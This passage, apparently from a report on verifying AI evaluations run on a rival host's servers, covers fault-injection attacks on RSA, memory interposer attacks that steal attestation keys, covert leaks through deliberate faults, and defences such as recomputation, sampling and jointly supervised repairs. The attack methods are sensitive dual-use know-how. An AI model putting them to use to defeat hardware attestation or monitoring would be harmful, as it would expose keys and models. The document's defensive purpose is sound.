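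The simplest way to limit what the sensor data reveals is to release only threshold alarms. In a three-day test, one yes-or-no report a minute comes to 4,320 bits, or 540 bytes, compared with terabytes for the full record. If there are no alarms, the reports reveal almost nothing except that the voltage stayed within its limits. An encryption key fits easily in 540 bytes, so a malicious sensor could leak one through false alarms. However, this would take hundreds of bits of irregular alarms, which the parties would notice. The threshold must also be low enough that the model's own bursts of activity don't trigger alarms, which would reveal the workload's pattern.

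The parties could also share only coarse figures, such as the lowest and highest voltage in each minute. These show how severe a dip was, which an alarm does not. An average would reveal less about secrets but would hide the glitch, as the earlier calculation shows. Even one pair of numbers a minute might reveal that a model had stopped work early, which could help a host decide which runs to interrupt. The parties could prevent that by releasing the figures only after the test, while still sending alarms immediately.

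The full record could also stay inside the seals, encrypted so that opening it takes both parties' keys. The signed hashes would prove that nobody had changed it. But a party could start a dispute just to see the record. A host, for example, might disturb the power on purpose and then demand an investigation. The parties could limit what such a party would gain by storing only the millisecond around each alarm. At 10 million readings a second, this is 10,000 readings, or 20 kilobytes, and covers a twentieth of a word. A program that both sides had inspected could also examine the readings inside the sealed area and release only a short finding, such as the depth and length of the dip.

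Immediate alarms, delayed minute-by-minute limits and short sealed recordings together seem to answer most of the objection. The sensor itself could still contain a hidden transmitter or memory. The parties can reduce this risk by examining samples and sending all output through a link that both can read, but they cannot rule it out.

### Filters and stored energy inside the seal

Power-smoothing equipment inside the seals would weaken disturbances from the host's supply and hide changes in the workload from the host's meters. Suppose a 100-kilowatt rack's power use swings by 50 kilowatts for ten seconds at a time. A small battery could keep the metered load nearly constant by storing or supplying the difference, which is 500 kilojoules (0.14 kilowatt-hours) per swing.

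Longer changes are harder to hide. If a test finished an hour early and the load fell by 50 kilowatts, the battery would have to absorb 50 kilowatt-hours. It is easier to keep the GPUs busy with meaningless calculations until the scheduled end. This wastes electricity, but it hides an early finish, which is the clearest sign of how a test went.

A server could also run its most sensitive steps on stored energy instead of the host's electricity. It could disconnect from the supply while it checks signatures, uses its keys or adds up the score, and reconnect afterwards. A 10-kilowatt server needs about 0.8 kilowatt-hours to run for five minutes. Running that server on batteries for a whole three-day test would take 720 kilowatt-hours, which is impractical inside a rack.

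Energy storage closer to the chip helps against faster disturbances. *Voltage regulator assisted lightweight countermeasure against fault injection attacks* (2020) found that a cryptographic circuit's resistance to voltage glitches depends on the capacitor size and the number of phases (parallel stages) in its on-chip regulator. The design also scrambles the output when it detects a fault, so that an attacker cannot use the wrong result to work out the key.

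Cooling can have a similar buffer. Petrie and Aarne describe a closed loop of liquid inside the enclosure that passes its heat to the host's coolant at the boundary. If the loop held 200 litres of water and the host's cooling stopped, a 100-kilowatt rack would warm the water by 1°C about every eight seconds. The water would take over a minute to warm by 10°C, which is enough time to save the answers and shut down in an orderly way. The buffer would not protect against a host that warmed the coolant slowly.

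Filters and batteries at the inlet cannot correct a wrong command from the management controller to the regulator, because the regulator comes after them. A sensor at the regulator's output would still be needed to detect the resulting voltage change. In the Plundervolt tests, a commanded drop took a fraction of a millisecond to take effect, so a sensor fast enough to catch microsecond dips would take many readings in that time. Batteries also wear out, and somebody has to open the rack to replace them.

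## Checking the results by recomputation and sampling

Sensors can miss a fault, and even a full record of voltage and temperature doesn't show whether a disturbance changed the score. The two sides can therefore also check the results directly. This works whether a wrong number came from the host's interference, a defective chip or a software bug, but it requires extra computing.

### Checking a signature before releasing it

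Boneh and colleagues recommend blocking the RSA attack by verifying every signature before releasing it. In the earlier example, verifying the faulty signature 48 would give 126 instead of the message, 5, so the chip would withhold the signature.

Verifying an RSA signature takes little extra time. Signing in two halves with a 2,048-bit key takes about as long as 770 full-length multiplications. Verification adds 17 multiplications, or about 2%, with the usual public exponent of 65,537, and only two with an exponent of 3. Boneh and colleagues note that verification appears to require a lot of computation for some other schemes, such as the US standard DSS.

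They also describe a check by Adi Shamir, one of RSA's inventors, that takes little computation. The chip picks a small random number r and computes the two halves modulo p × r and q × r, instead of p and q. Both halves must leave the same remainder when divided by r. With r = 7, the halves in the example are 26 and 47, which both leave 5. If a fault turns the 47 into 48, that half leaves 6, and the chip stops. A random error goes undetected about one time in r, which is one in seven here but one in four billion for a 32-bit r. The check does not cover the step that combines the halves.

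An attacker might use a second fault to make the chip skip the check. Kim and Quisquater (2007), in *Fault Attacks for CRT Based RSA*, did this on a small 8-bit chip that used a published defence. The first voltage glitch corrupted one half of the signature. The second made the chip skip the final step, which would have scrambled the faulty result, so they could work out the secret primes from the output. The second glitch was harder to get right, and the chip sometimes froze. Trichina and Korkikyan (2010), in *Multi fault laser attacks on protected CRT-RSA*, suggest that other researchers paid little attention to the attack because the chip was outdated.

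A host would need many attempts to do this on a server. The PMFault attack revealed a key in 26% of its tests. If a second fault skipped the check one time in 100, which is a guess, the host would need about 385 attempts on average. Around 100 of those would end in a failed check, so the visiting party's software could stop signing long before the attack succeeded. Kim and Quisquater also propose adding a random number to the signature before the check and removing it afterwards, so that an attacker who skips the last step gets a useless number.

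Checking a result before releasing it can itself leak the key. *Checking before output may not be enough against fault-based cryptanalysis* (Yen and Joye, 2000) describes an attack in which the attacker learns key bits only from whether the device gave a correct answer after a fault. For example, some programs do the same multiplication for every bit of the key, so that their timing doesn't reveal it, and discard the product when the bit is 0. A fault in that multiplication affects the signature only if the bit is 1, so the attacker can read the bit from whether the device withholds the signature. This would take about one well-timed fault per bit, so a low limit on failed checks also blocks this attack.

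### Repeating the work on separate hardware

Most of a model's calculations cannot be checked quickly, as a signature can, but a second computer can repeat them. Chen and colleagues, who built VoltPillager, advise cloud customers who distrust their host to run computations redundantly.

Running a full second copy of a computation at least doubles the computing needed. *Orthrus* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that needs less computing because it repeats only selected operations, on another core of the same processor. It slowed four applications by 2–6% and caught 87% of the data corruptions that the researchers injected, or 96% with four cores set aside for checking. The system prioritises operations it has not checked recently, because a defective core tends to repeat its errors. A brief glitch caused by a host need not repeat, so these detection rates may not apply to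 such attacks.

Orthrus also misses errors that corrupt both copies in the same way, which are more likely when the copies share a power supply. Suppose a disturbance gives each copy a 1% chance of answering a four-option question wrongly. If the copies fail independently, they choose the same wrong answer about once in 30,000 questions (0.01 × 0.01 / 3). If they run the same step at the same moment on similar chips, the same slow path may fail in both. In the worst case, they would agree on a wrong answer once in 100 questions. Chips vary, so the true rate would lie between these two figures, but nobody seems to have published a test of duplicate AI servers on one disturbed supply.

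Adding a third copy and taking a majority vote doesn't help when two copies have the same error, because they would outvote the correct one. Running the second copy an hour later helps, since the host would have to disturb the same step again. A separate power source and a different make of hardware help more.

Cankaya's 2026 working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a small checking facility inside the monitored data centre. It would contain at least three sets of computers from different supply chains, one trusted by each state and one by a third party. No result would leave until all three agree. Each state could still use fast commercial processors it does not fully trust, provided that a simpler trusted device compares the results. The fast processor never receives the expected answer, so it has to do the calculation to match it.

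Cankaya lists how to power this facility securely as an open question. Checking only a sample of the answers would make this easier. If a 10-kilowatt server could repeat the sampled answers in ten minutes, it would need 1.7 kilowatt-hours, which a battery charged beforehand could supply.

### Making AI arithmetic repeatable

Two computers that are both working correctly can give slightly different results for the same model and question, because floating-point arithmetic rounds after each step and the result can depend on the order of the steps. In a common 16-bit format, (65,504 − 65,504) + 1 gives 1, but 65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) gives 0 because the format cannot store −65,503 and rounds it to −65,504. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) report in *Hawkeye* that multiplying the same two short lists of numbers gave 0 on one NVIDIA GPU and 0.0020 on another.

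The order can also change on a single machine with the batch size, which is the number of requests it handles together. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports that changing the batch size altered results by about 10⁻⁷ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻⁴ in 16-bit. Even differences this small can matter when a model gives two possible next words almost the same probability. Two computers may then pick different words, and the rest of their answers may have little in common.

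These differences are mostly predictable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran language models repeatedly on NVIDIA GPUs and got identical bits, even on different cards, as long as the GPU model and software settings stayed the same. To repeat a calculation exactly, a checker needs to know the GPU model, the weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among GPUs, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes during a run, and recording it takes one number per step.

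The exception was some software for compressed models, in which parts of the GPU add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. That order can depend on clock speed and overheating. A host might therefore change an answer by warming the coolant, without causing a fault, so the two sides should agree in advance not to use such software.

The checker does not need the same type of GPU. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced, bit for bit, the calculations a small language model made on four types of GPU. The program does not yet cover the more complicated design of most leading models. Training also uses more operations that run in an unpredictable order, so fine-tuning would need special software.

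Another approach is to change the arithmetic. Earlier software that fixed the order of additions reduced the number of requests a server could handle by about 20%, although the developers of DeepSeek-V4 report a much smaller reduction with theirs. Sums of whole numbers are the same in any order, so the order does not need to be fixed. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes an engine that uses only whole numbers and produces identical bits on a CPU and a GPU.

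Faults are much easier to detect when a computation can be repeated exactly. The server can store a hash of the model's internal values at the end of each answer, and a checker can repeat the computation and compare hashes. A fault will usually change the hash even if it leaves the answer unchanged, so the checker can also detect faults that did no harm.

A computer generates a model's random word choices from a starting number called a seed. If both sides agree on the seed before the test, a restarted run with the same settings gives the same answers. This removes most of the benefit of restarting a test until it gives the desired answer. It does not fully work for tests in which the model acts on other systems, because their responses can vary.

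### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. In 1977, the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick way to check such a product. To test whether AB = C, the checker picks a random vector r, a list of zeros and ones, and compares A(Br) with Cr. If they differ, C is wrong.

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a fault has turned the 50 into 51. With r = (0, 1), Br is (6, 8) and A(Br) is (22, 50), while Cr is (22, 51), so the check finds the error. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), so the check misses it. Two of the four possible vectors reveal the error.

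A single trial misses an error with probability at most one half. Let D = AB − C, and suppose D has a non-zero entry in row i and column j. If all entries of r except entry j are fixed, changing entry j from 0 to 1 changes entry i of Dr, so entry i of Dr can be zero for at most one of the two values. The check misses the error only if every entry of Dr is zero, so at least one of the two values reveals the error. After k independent trials, the chance of missing the error is at most 1/2ᵏ, which is less than one in a million after 20 trials.

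Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications. One trial of Freivalds' check takes about 50 million, so 20 trials add about 1.5%. The saving disappears when B has only one column, as it does when a model generates a single answer word by word, so the check is useful mainly when the server processes a whole question at once or generates many answers together.

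Rounding makes the comparison less exact. In this example, each entry of Cr is the sum of about 2,048 rounded numbers. If each number has a rounding error of up to 0.001, the sum will typically be off by about 0.03. To avoid false alarms across 4,096 rows, the checker might accept differences of up to 0.2. A fault that changed one number by 0.1 could then pass, but large errors, such as those in an exponent, would still exceed this limit. With whole-number arithmetic, the checker needs no tolerance.

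The check also passes when the server correctly multiplies the wrong numbers. If a fault has changed a weight in A, the same mistake affects both A(Br) and C, so the check still passes. The checker therefore needs its own copy of the weights. It should also choose r only after the server has committed to C, so that nobody can place errors in the columns that r leaves out.

### How many answers to check

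A sample is often enough. If a share p of the answers is wrong and the checker tests n at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong answer is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. It does not depend on the total number of answers, provided that the total is much larger than the sample. Cankaya's overview gives these figures:

| Answers checked | Chance of finding a 1% error rate | Chance of finding a 0.1% error rate |
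|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

In the pass-mark example, eight randomly changed answers out of 1,000 were enough to make a model fail about half the time. Checking a random sample of 300 answers would have a 94% chance of finding at least one of the eight. The host must not know in advance which answers the checker will pick, so the server should send out hashes of all its answers before the sample is drawn.

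Recomputing a sample of answers takes a modest amount of computation. Cankaya counts two operations per active weight for each token (a word or part of a word). At 100 billion active weights and 6,000 tokens per answer, 300 answers take 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations. One recent server processor would need at least 3.7 hours at its top speed, and probably much longer in practice.

Sampling usually misses a single well-aimed fault. If the host changes one answer out of 1,000, checking 300 answers finds the change 30% of the time. If it corrupts one step out of a million, checking 300 steps finds the fault 0.03% of the time. Checking every answer would still miss an error in the scoring program.

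The two sides should check every step in which a single error could decide the outcome, including loading the weights, signing messages and adding up the score. These steps all take little work to repeat. A wrong weight is easier to find than a brief fault because it affects many answers. If the checker uses its own copy of the weights and compares hashes, the first answer it repeats will probably reveal the difference.

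### When a check fails

A failed check shows that two results differ but not why, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem. The cause could be sabotage, a chance bit flip or a mistake in the checking software. If a cheater can pass off every failure as a malfunction, the threat of detection deters much less. But if the visiting party treats every malfunction as cheating, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement.

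How strongly a failed check suggests tampering depends on how often checks fail without it. Suppose the visiting party thinks there is a 1% chance that the host will tamper with a test, and that tampering would make a check fail 95% of the time. At the natural error rates given earlier, the 64-server cluster has about a 17% chance of a silent error in a month. If the checks catch all such errors, a failed check raises the probability of tampering from 1% to only about 5%.

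In a three-day test on one server, the probability of a natural silent error is about 0.03%, so a failed check would raise the probability of tampering to 97%. But if the checking software has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, that probability falls to 48%. The two sides can therefore learn much more from a failed check if they test the software thoroughly beforehand.

An investigation could start by repeating the calculation on the original machine and on others. If every computer disagrees with the recorded result in the same way, the record or the software settings may be wrong. If only the original machine makes the error again, it probably has a defective chip. A disturbance is more likely if the error never returns, sensors recorded a voltage dip when it occurred, and several machines failed together. Even then, the host may not have caused the disturbance. A host that had planted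 a defective chip would also leave the same evidence as an honest host whose chip happened to be defective.

Cankaya proposes that both sides identify the usual causes of false alarms before deployment and agree on steps, each disclosing more than the last, that end in a finding of technical error or malice. Cankaya does not specify the steps. The two sides can often correct the score before they know the cause. If the arithmetic is repeatable and the seed is fixed, the recomputed answer is the one the server should have given, and it can replace the wrong one.

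### The fault budget and its leak

A fault budget is the number of unexplained failures that the two sides agree to tolerate before an investigation starts. It prevents a dispute over every bit flip, but it also lets a dishonest party cause some failures deliberately without triggering an investigation.

The visiting party could use deliberate faults to send out secrets. Its computer in the checking facility has to see the host's model to repeat the model's answers. If that computer deliberately reports a wrong result, the comparison fails, and the visiting party can tell from outside that a result is missing. Cankaya puts the leak at one bit per deliberate fault and calls for an agreed limit.

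The leak is larger if the visiting party can see which tests failed. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 failures from 1,000 tests, so the choice can carry about 78 bits (the base-2 logarithm of that number), or nearly eight per failure. Someone who knew 78 bits of a 128-bit AES key would have to try about 10¹⁵ possibilities for the rest, which a state could do. But 78 bits would reveal almost nothing about the weights of a large model, which total more than a trillion bits.

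| Failures allowed in 1,000 tests | Bits leaked if outsiders see which tests failed | Bits leaked if they see only the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 19 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 78 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 191 | 5 |

Releasing only the total at the end reduces the leak from 78 bits to 3.5, because a total between 0 and 10 has only 11 possible values. However, the visiting party then learns of a problem later. The facility could still send an immediate alarm when the failures exceed the budget. The timing of each message can also carry information, so Cankaya proposes sending results in batches or after random delays.

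The budget should be only slightly larger than an honest host needs. At ByteDance's rate of silent errors, the 64-server cluster would have more than two errors in about 0.1% of months. With a budget of two, hardware errors would therefore rarely cause a false alarm, though software errors might require a larger budget.

Different kinds of failure should have separate limits. A wrong answer that the checkers correct does little harm, but a failed signature check may be a sign that someone is trying to steal a key. The two sides could tolerate a few wrong answers but stop the machine at the first or second failed signature check.

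### What recomputation cannot undo

Recomputation can correct a score, but it cannot undo the leak of a secret. If the server releases a faulty RSA signature and a checker finds the error an hour later, the visiting party can replace the key, but the host may already have recovered the old one and used it to decrypt the model. Replacing the key does not take back any weights or test questions the host has already obtained.

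A check that compares only a program's answers can miss a fault that leaks data. For example, the Plundervolt fault that redirected an enclave's data into unprotected memory could leave the answer correct.

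## Who may repair the hardware, and under what rules

Sensors and recomputation are useful only while the machine inside the seals is the one both sides inspected. A repair can change that machine. It is the only time the agreement lets anyone break the seals and handle the circuit boards, so the host's staff could use it to carry out physical attacks that the chip makers don't claim to prevent. If the staff worked alone, the new seals would show only that nobody had opened the case since the repair.

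Banning repairs would be impractical in a cluster that runs for years. At the failure rates given earlier, the 64-server cluster would need a GPU repair every two to three and a half months, and fans, disks and power supplies fail too.

### What a technician could change

Repairs give technicians a good reason to bring in new parts and take old ones away. A replacement power supply could have a weakened low-voltage safeguard. A replacement GPU could be one that the host found to be defective in its own fleet and saved for an attack. Either part would still come from the right manufacturer and pass a quick test.

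A technician could also alter the software on the management controller. The PMFault attack did this over the network on an older board, but the next generation of boards accepts only updates signed by the manufacturer. Someone with the case open might get around that check by replacing the memory chip that holds the controller's software, unless the controller also verifies its software each time it starts. This is an inference, because the PMFault paper did not test it on the newer board.

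The third possibility is an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the processor. Researchers published three interposer attacks in 2025.

### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium developed Battering RAM with colleagues in Birmingham, and the university says their interposer costs less than 50 euros. WireTap, developed at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used second-hand electronics costing less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Both attacks work only on servers with the older DDR4 memory. The WireTap group then extended its attack to DDR5, the current generation, and described the result in a 2026 poster, *TEE.fail* by Chuang, Seto and colleagues.

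| Attack | Cost | Target | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 | Protected memory read on Intel; attestation broken on AMD |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel servers with DDR4 | Attestation key stolen |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 | Attestation key stolen on Intel; a program's signing key stolen on AMD; GPU attestation borrowed from another computer |

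These attacks cause no faults, but the host could carry them out during a repair. KU Leuven says that an attacker could reach the circuit board through data centre maintenance staff, and could leave no trace. That presumably applies only after the device is removed, since an inspector could see one that was still attached. The researchers also told SecurityWeek that an attacker could tamper with memory modules during manufacturing or shipping, so a spare module could arrive with the device already on it.

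The visit can be short. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the researchers extracted the key within 45 minutes. Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signing operation to get Intel's key. But the processor must be running while the device records, and the attackers also need control of the operating system. If the server stays off while the case is open, the technician can't take the key during the visit and would have to leave the device inside.

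Hiding the device would be harder than building it. The TEE.fail set-up included a logic analyser, a laboratory instrument that records electrical signals, and nobody has shown that the whole set-up can be hidden inside a closed server. A state could probably make a smaller set-up, and the Battering RAM interposer is already small.

For now, protection has to come from the rules for repairs, because better software will not solve the problem. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption of its current processors through an update. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) also considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

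### Why a stolen key stays useful

An attestation key is a number, so a thief can copy it without removing anything from the machine. The host could then run altered software on an ordinary computer in another room and use the copied key to sign a statement that the agreed software is running in the sealed server. The visiting party would find the signature valid and send the decryption key for its model. This could happen months after the repair, when the device is no longer there. Chuang and colleagues took their key from a machine that Intel's attestation service rated as fully up to date, and could then sign forged statements on any processor.

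The visiting party's list of inspected chips does not protect against a key stolen during a repair, because that key belongs to a chip on the list.

Sakurai notes that attestation keys change with every security update, so a visiting party that insists on the latest version would reject a key stolen before the update. But the host could steal the new key at the next unsupervised repair. An update does not help if the host has extracted the permanent seed from an AMD chip, as in the attack on AMD's co-processor.

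The surest remedy is to remove a chip from the list after any opening that took place without both sides watching. Sakurai points out that revocation through the manufacturer can be slow, because somebody must report the problem before the manufacturer can act. In TEE Anchor, the organisation that manages a machine issues its own certificate for the chip and can cancel it without asking anyone. Checking the certificate took about five milliseconds in tests on Intel systems. In the server-room example, that organisation would be the host, so the two sides would need to change the scheme. Both could sign each certificate, and either could cancel it.

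*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes another design, which links the processor's attestation to a second security chip certified by the cloud company. A customer can then verify that a program is running in that company's data centre. The paper assumes that the company is a disinterested third party that would lose more in reputation and revenue than it could gain by attacking its own machines. A rival host is not disinterested, so its certificate would be worth little.

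The design might still work if the second chip belonged to the visiting party, which would install it just before the seals go on. A forged statement from another room would then fail, as long as only the agreed software in the sealed server could use the chip. Sakurai objects that such chips have their own weaknesses and take 0.3 to 0.55 seconds per signature, though that delay is trivial in a test that lasts days. A more serious problem is that the host would probably object to having a rival's chip inside its server.

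### What FIPS 140 and NIST SP 800-53 require

NIST's *FIPS 140-2*, the predecessor of FIPS 140-3, is a US standard for devices that store cryptographic keys. It defines a maintenance role for people who carry out physical repairs or run diagnostics. The device must erase its unencrypted secret keys and other unprotected secrets when somebody enters this role, and again when they leave it. The first erasure keeps the users' secrets from the technician, and the second presumably removes any keys the technician loaded during the work.

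At Level 1, the operator can erase the secrets by following a written procedure. At Level 3, circuits in the device must erase them immediately when someone opens a door or removes a cover, and these circuits must keep working for as long as the device holds keys. A server would therefore need a battery, since the host could otherwise cut the power before opening the case. Level 3 also requires that any ventilation holes be built so that nobody can push a probe through them undetected, for example by bending the air passage at a right angle. NIST adds that tamper-response circuits do not replace seals that show tampering, so a sealed server would need both.

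NIST published FIPS 140-3, *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules*, in 2019. The changes described below come mainly from a comparison by the testing laboratory atsec, *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements Introduced with FIPS 140-3 (ISO/IEC 19790)* (2020). *FIPS 140-3*, a guide by the consultancy Corsec, confirms that the maintenance role still exists.

| Subject | FIPS 140-2 | FIPS 140-3 |
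|---|---|---|
| Roles that every device must support | User and crypto officer (administrator) | Crypto officer only |
| Maintenance role | Compulsory if the device allows maintenance | Kept, but not among the compulsory roles |
| What the device must erase | Unencrypted secret keys and other unprotected secrets | All unprotected security parameters, including public ones |
| Confirmation of erasure | No signal required | A status signal at Levels 2 to 4 |
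| Seals | No numbering required | Individually identified at Levels 3 and 4 |
| Protection or testing for abnormal voltage and temperature | Level 4 | Level 3 and above |

Erasing public parameters is useful because a device uses public keys to check who signed an update. A technician who replaced such a key with their own could later install altered software. Individually identified seals are useful for a similar reason, since a technician could otherwise break one seal and put on another that looks the same.

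The rules also keep changing. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025) is the third edition of the international standard on which FIPS 140-3 is based. It replaced the 2012 edition and added an annex on secure development, manufacturing and operation. An agreement between the two states should therefore name the edition it relies on.

An AI server could follow the erasure rule only in part. It can delete the model, the test questions and the keys for the current session, but an AMD processor cannot delete the permanent seed behind its attestation keys. Erasure also doesn't protect secrets that arrive after the repair, which the technician can capture by leaving a device behind.

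Under NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for US government computer systems, an organisation must keep a list of authorised maintenance staff and have a qualified employee supervise anyone who lacks the necessary clearance. It must also approve technicians' tools, record each repair, and check afterwards that the security measures still work. It must approve and monitor remote maintenance, and close the connection when the work is finished.

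A US defence security guide reproduced by STIG Viewer (2020) defines remote maintenance as work by people who communicate through a network, whether external or internal. A host's technician who logs in to the management controller from the next room is therefore doing remote maintenance. The two sides should apply the same approval rule to that login as to opening the case, because the PMFault attack shows how much someone can do with that access.

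These controls are sensible, but NIST wrote them for a single organisation that wants to protect its own systems. In the server-room example, that organisation would be the host, which would choose the staff, approve the tools and write the records. The visiting party would also need to agree to each of these decisions.

### How far arms control is a guide

Inspectors have long used monitoring equipment at sites run by others. After the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of missiles, US inspectors watched the gate of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. The International Atomic Energy Agency leaves cameras and seals in nuclear facilities. Host countries operate the stations in the network that detects nuclear tests.

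The comparison with computers fails in two ways. A camera that loses power usually leaves an obvious gap in its record, and inspectors can count the missiles again, but a server whose power supply is disturbed might produce a wrong answer that looks normal. Also, unlike removing a missile from a factory, stealing a key or model by copying it leaves the original in place, so a later inspection finds nothing missing.

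Cankaya asks what lessons from nuclear, chemical and biological verification would help to decide whether a technical failure was deliberate, and leaves the question open. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against well-resourced states, but argue that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for technology that is not ready. Joint repair is an application of that idea.

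### One repair from failure to return

Suppose a GPU in the 64-server cluster fails on the twelfth day of a month of tests. The table gives a possible procedure. The times are rough estimates because nobody seems to have published a trial of such a repair. They assume an inspector from the visiting party is already at the site.

| Step | Attack it blocks | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Save the error log, erase all secrets and switch the server off | Reading the model or keys from the open machine | 15 minutes |
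| Record the reason for the repair, with both signatures | Inventing a failure to gain access | 30 minutes |
| Check the old seals and open the case together | Hiding an earlier entry; unsupervised changes | 30 minutes |
| Draw a spare at random from the joint stock and fit it | Supplying a part altered in advance | 45 minutes |
| Seal the removed part in joint storage | Destroying evidence; searching the part for secrets | 15 minutes |
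| Check the firmware, and change it only if both sides approve | Installing an altered or outdated version | 30 minutes |
| Run calculations with known answers | Fitting a defective part | 4 hours |
| Inspect the boards again and put on new numbered seals | Leaving an interposer or other device inside | 30 minutes |
| Request a new attestation and compare the chip's identity with the list | Swapping the processor; starting the wrong software | 15 minutes |

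The whole repair takes seven and a half hours. At the expected rate of 0.3 to 0.5 GPU repairs a month, the cluster would lose two to four server-hours a month, out of about 46,000. The inspector's time is the larger burden. If the visiting party had to send someone from abroad, the server might go unrepaired for days.

The error log has to be copied off the server before the erasure, or the two sides will lose the best evidence of why the GPU failed. It should contain only error codes, times and sensor readings, in a format both sides have agreed on, so that nobody can use it to smuggle out secrets. The server should then stay off for a few minutes before anyone opens it, because memory chips keep their contents briefly after losing power.

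While the case is open, the server should be disconnected from the host's power and the management network. One technician does the work while the other watches. Cankaya recommends continuous monitoring of who enters the data centre and which devices they touch, including during maintenance. The host also needs protection, because the visiting party could use its inspector to steal secrets or plant a device. Cankaya suggests that a host could ask for inspection teams whose members have diverse backgrounds and watch each other.

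The random draw makes it risky to alter the spares. Suppose the joint stock contains 20 GPUs, of which the host has secretly altered four. The technicians draw one to install and two more to take apart. The chance that they install an altered GPU is 4/20, or 20%. The chance that at least one of the two they take apart is altered is

1 − (16/20 × 15/19) = 37%

The host would have only a 14% chance of getting an altered GPU into the server without an alteration being found in either of the other two. If it had altered just one GPU, that GPU would have a 5% chance of being installed and a 10% chance of being taken apart. These figures assume that the examination finds every alteration. It should find an added circuit board, but a change within the silicon is so hard to see that Cankaya would not trust a chip made by the other side even after inspection. Taking two GPUs apart for every repair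 is also expensive, though the two sides could X-ray a GPU instead and return it to the stock.

The removed part should stay in storage that neither side can open alone. A broken GPU is useful evidence because an engineer can check it for signs of overvoltage or overheating. But a disk keeps its contents without power, so the visiting party might prefer to destroy it in front of both technicians. If the server stored only encrypted data, they could first examine the disk's electronics.

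A replacement GPU may come with different firmware from the original, so technicians should compare a hash of its firmware with that of the approved version before using it. The attack by Shen and Qin showed that an older version may be as dangerous as an altered one. The new GPU must also be the same model as the old one, or a checker may no longer reproduce the server's answers exactly.

Four hours of testing will not find every defect, because standard tests miss many silently faulty GPUs. A better test would run the same ordinary AI work on the new GPU and on another server, then compare the results. The two sides could also recheck a larger share of the repaired server's answers for the first few days after the repair.

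The final inspection must come before the new attestation. Chuang and colleagues could steal Intel's key from a single signing operation, so an interposer left in a memory slot could expose the key during the attestation itself. The technicians should compare every slot with photographs from the original inspection. They should do this before the four-hour test, in which the server should run only software that both sides have approved. Otherwise the host could use its control of the operating system to make the processor sign something during the test.

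Avoiding repairs during a test may be easier. The two sides could seal two extra servers at the start and switch to one of them whenever a server fails. At 0.5 GPU repairs a month, the chance of needing more than two replacements in a month is about 1.4%, counting only GPU failures. Duplicate fans and power supplies inside the case would cover many of the other failures. For a three-day test on a single server, the chance of needing a GPU repair is less than one in 1,000, so the rule could be to abandon a broken server and continue on another.

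### Fire, coolant leaks and other emergencies

The agreement should let anyone enter the room to protect people, since a fire crew cannot wait for an inspector, and should deal with the consequences for the machines afterward. When the fire alarm sounds or somebody opens a case, the servers should erase their secrets and shut down, as FIPS 140 requires of a Level 3 device when its cover is removed. The test can continue later from the last saved answer.

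Most coolant leaks don't require anyone to open the rack immediately. If the shut-off valve and circuit breaker are outside the seals, the host can stop the coolant and the electricity, and a tray under the rack can catch what has already leaked. The damage will probably not get much worse once the equipment is off, so the technicians can wait for the inspector. Access to the valve and breaker gives the host no new capability, because it already controls both supplies.

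The agreement should not exempt short emergency entries. Schneier calls TEE.fail a three-minute attack, so ten minutes alone with an open server could be enough to fit a device. After an emergency, the two sides should treat any server with a broken or unreadable seal as if the host had opened it without permission. They would remove its chips from the accepted list and leave it out of the test. Servers with intact seals could return after a joint check.

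This rule is expensive after a real fire, because smoke or water could damage many seals at once and the two sides might have to replace dozens of processors that nobody had touched. They could reduce the cost with battery-powered cameras that store their recordings in a fireproof box. If the recordings showed that nobody had gone near a rack, the two sides could inspect and reseal its servers. A camera that had stopped working would not count as evidence in the host's favour.

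### When the host causes the breakdown

A host that wants access to the boards could damage the hardware so that it needs repair. PMFault showed that a processor can be destroyed through the management controller. Running the coolant warm for years could also wear out fans, memory or power supplies. In both cases, the host would use the fault to create an opportunity for a different attack.

Counting repairs is a weak defence against sabotage. If the cluster naturally needs an average of 0.4 GPU repairs a month and the two sides investigate any month with three or more, an honest host would be investigated in about 0.8% of months. A host that caused one extra breakdown every month would be investigated in only about 6%. A lower threshold would catch more sabotage but would also lead to more investigations of honest hosts.

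The removed parts provide better evidence. If a voltage far above the processor's limit burned it out, the sensor at the regulator should have recorded it, and an examination might find matching damage. If the sensor recorded a normal voltage, ordinary wear is more likely. It would be much harder to tell whether wear from long-term heat was deliberate, since a host can legitimately keep a server room warm to save electricity. The parties could agree on a coolant temperature in advance and hold the host responsible for any long period above it.

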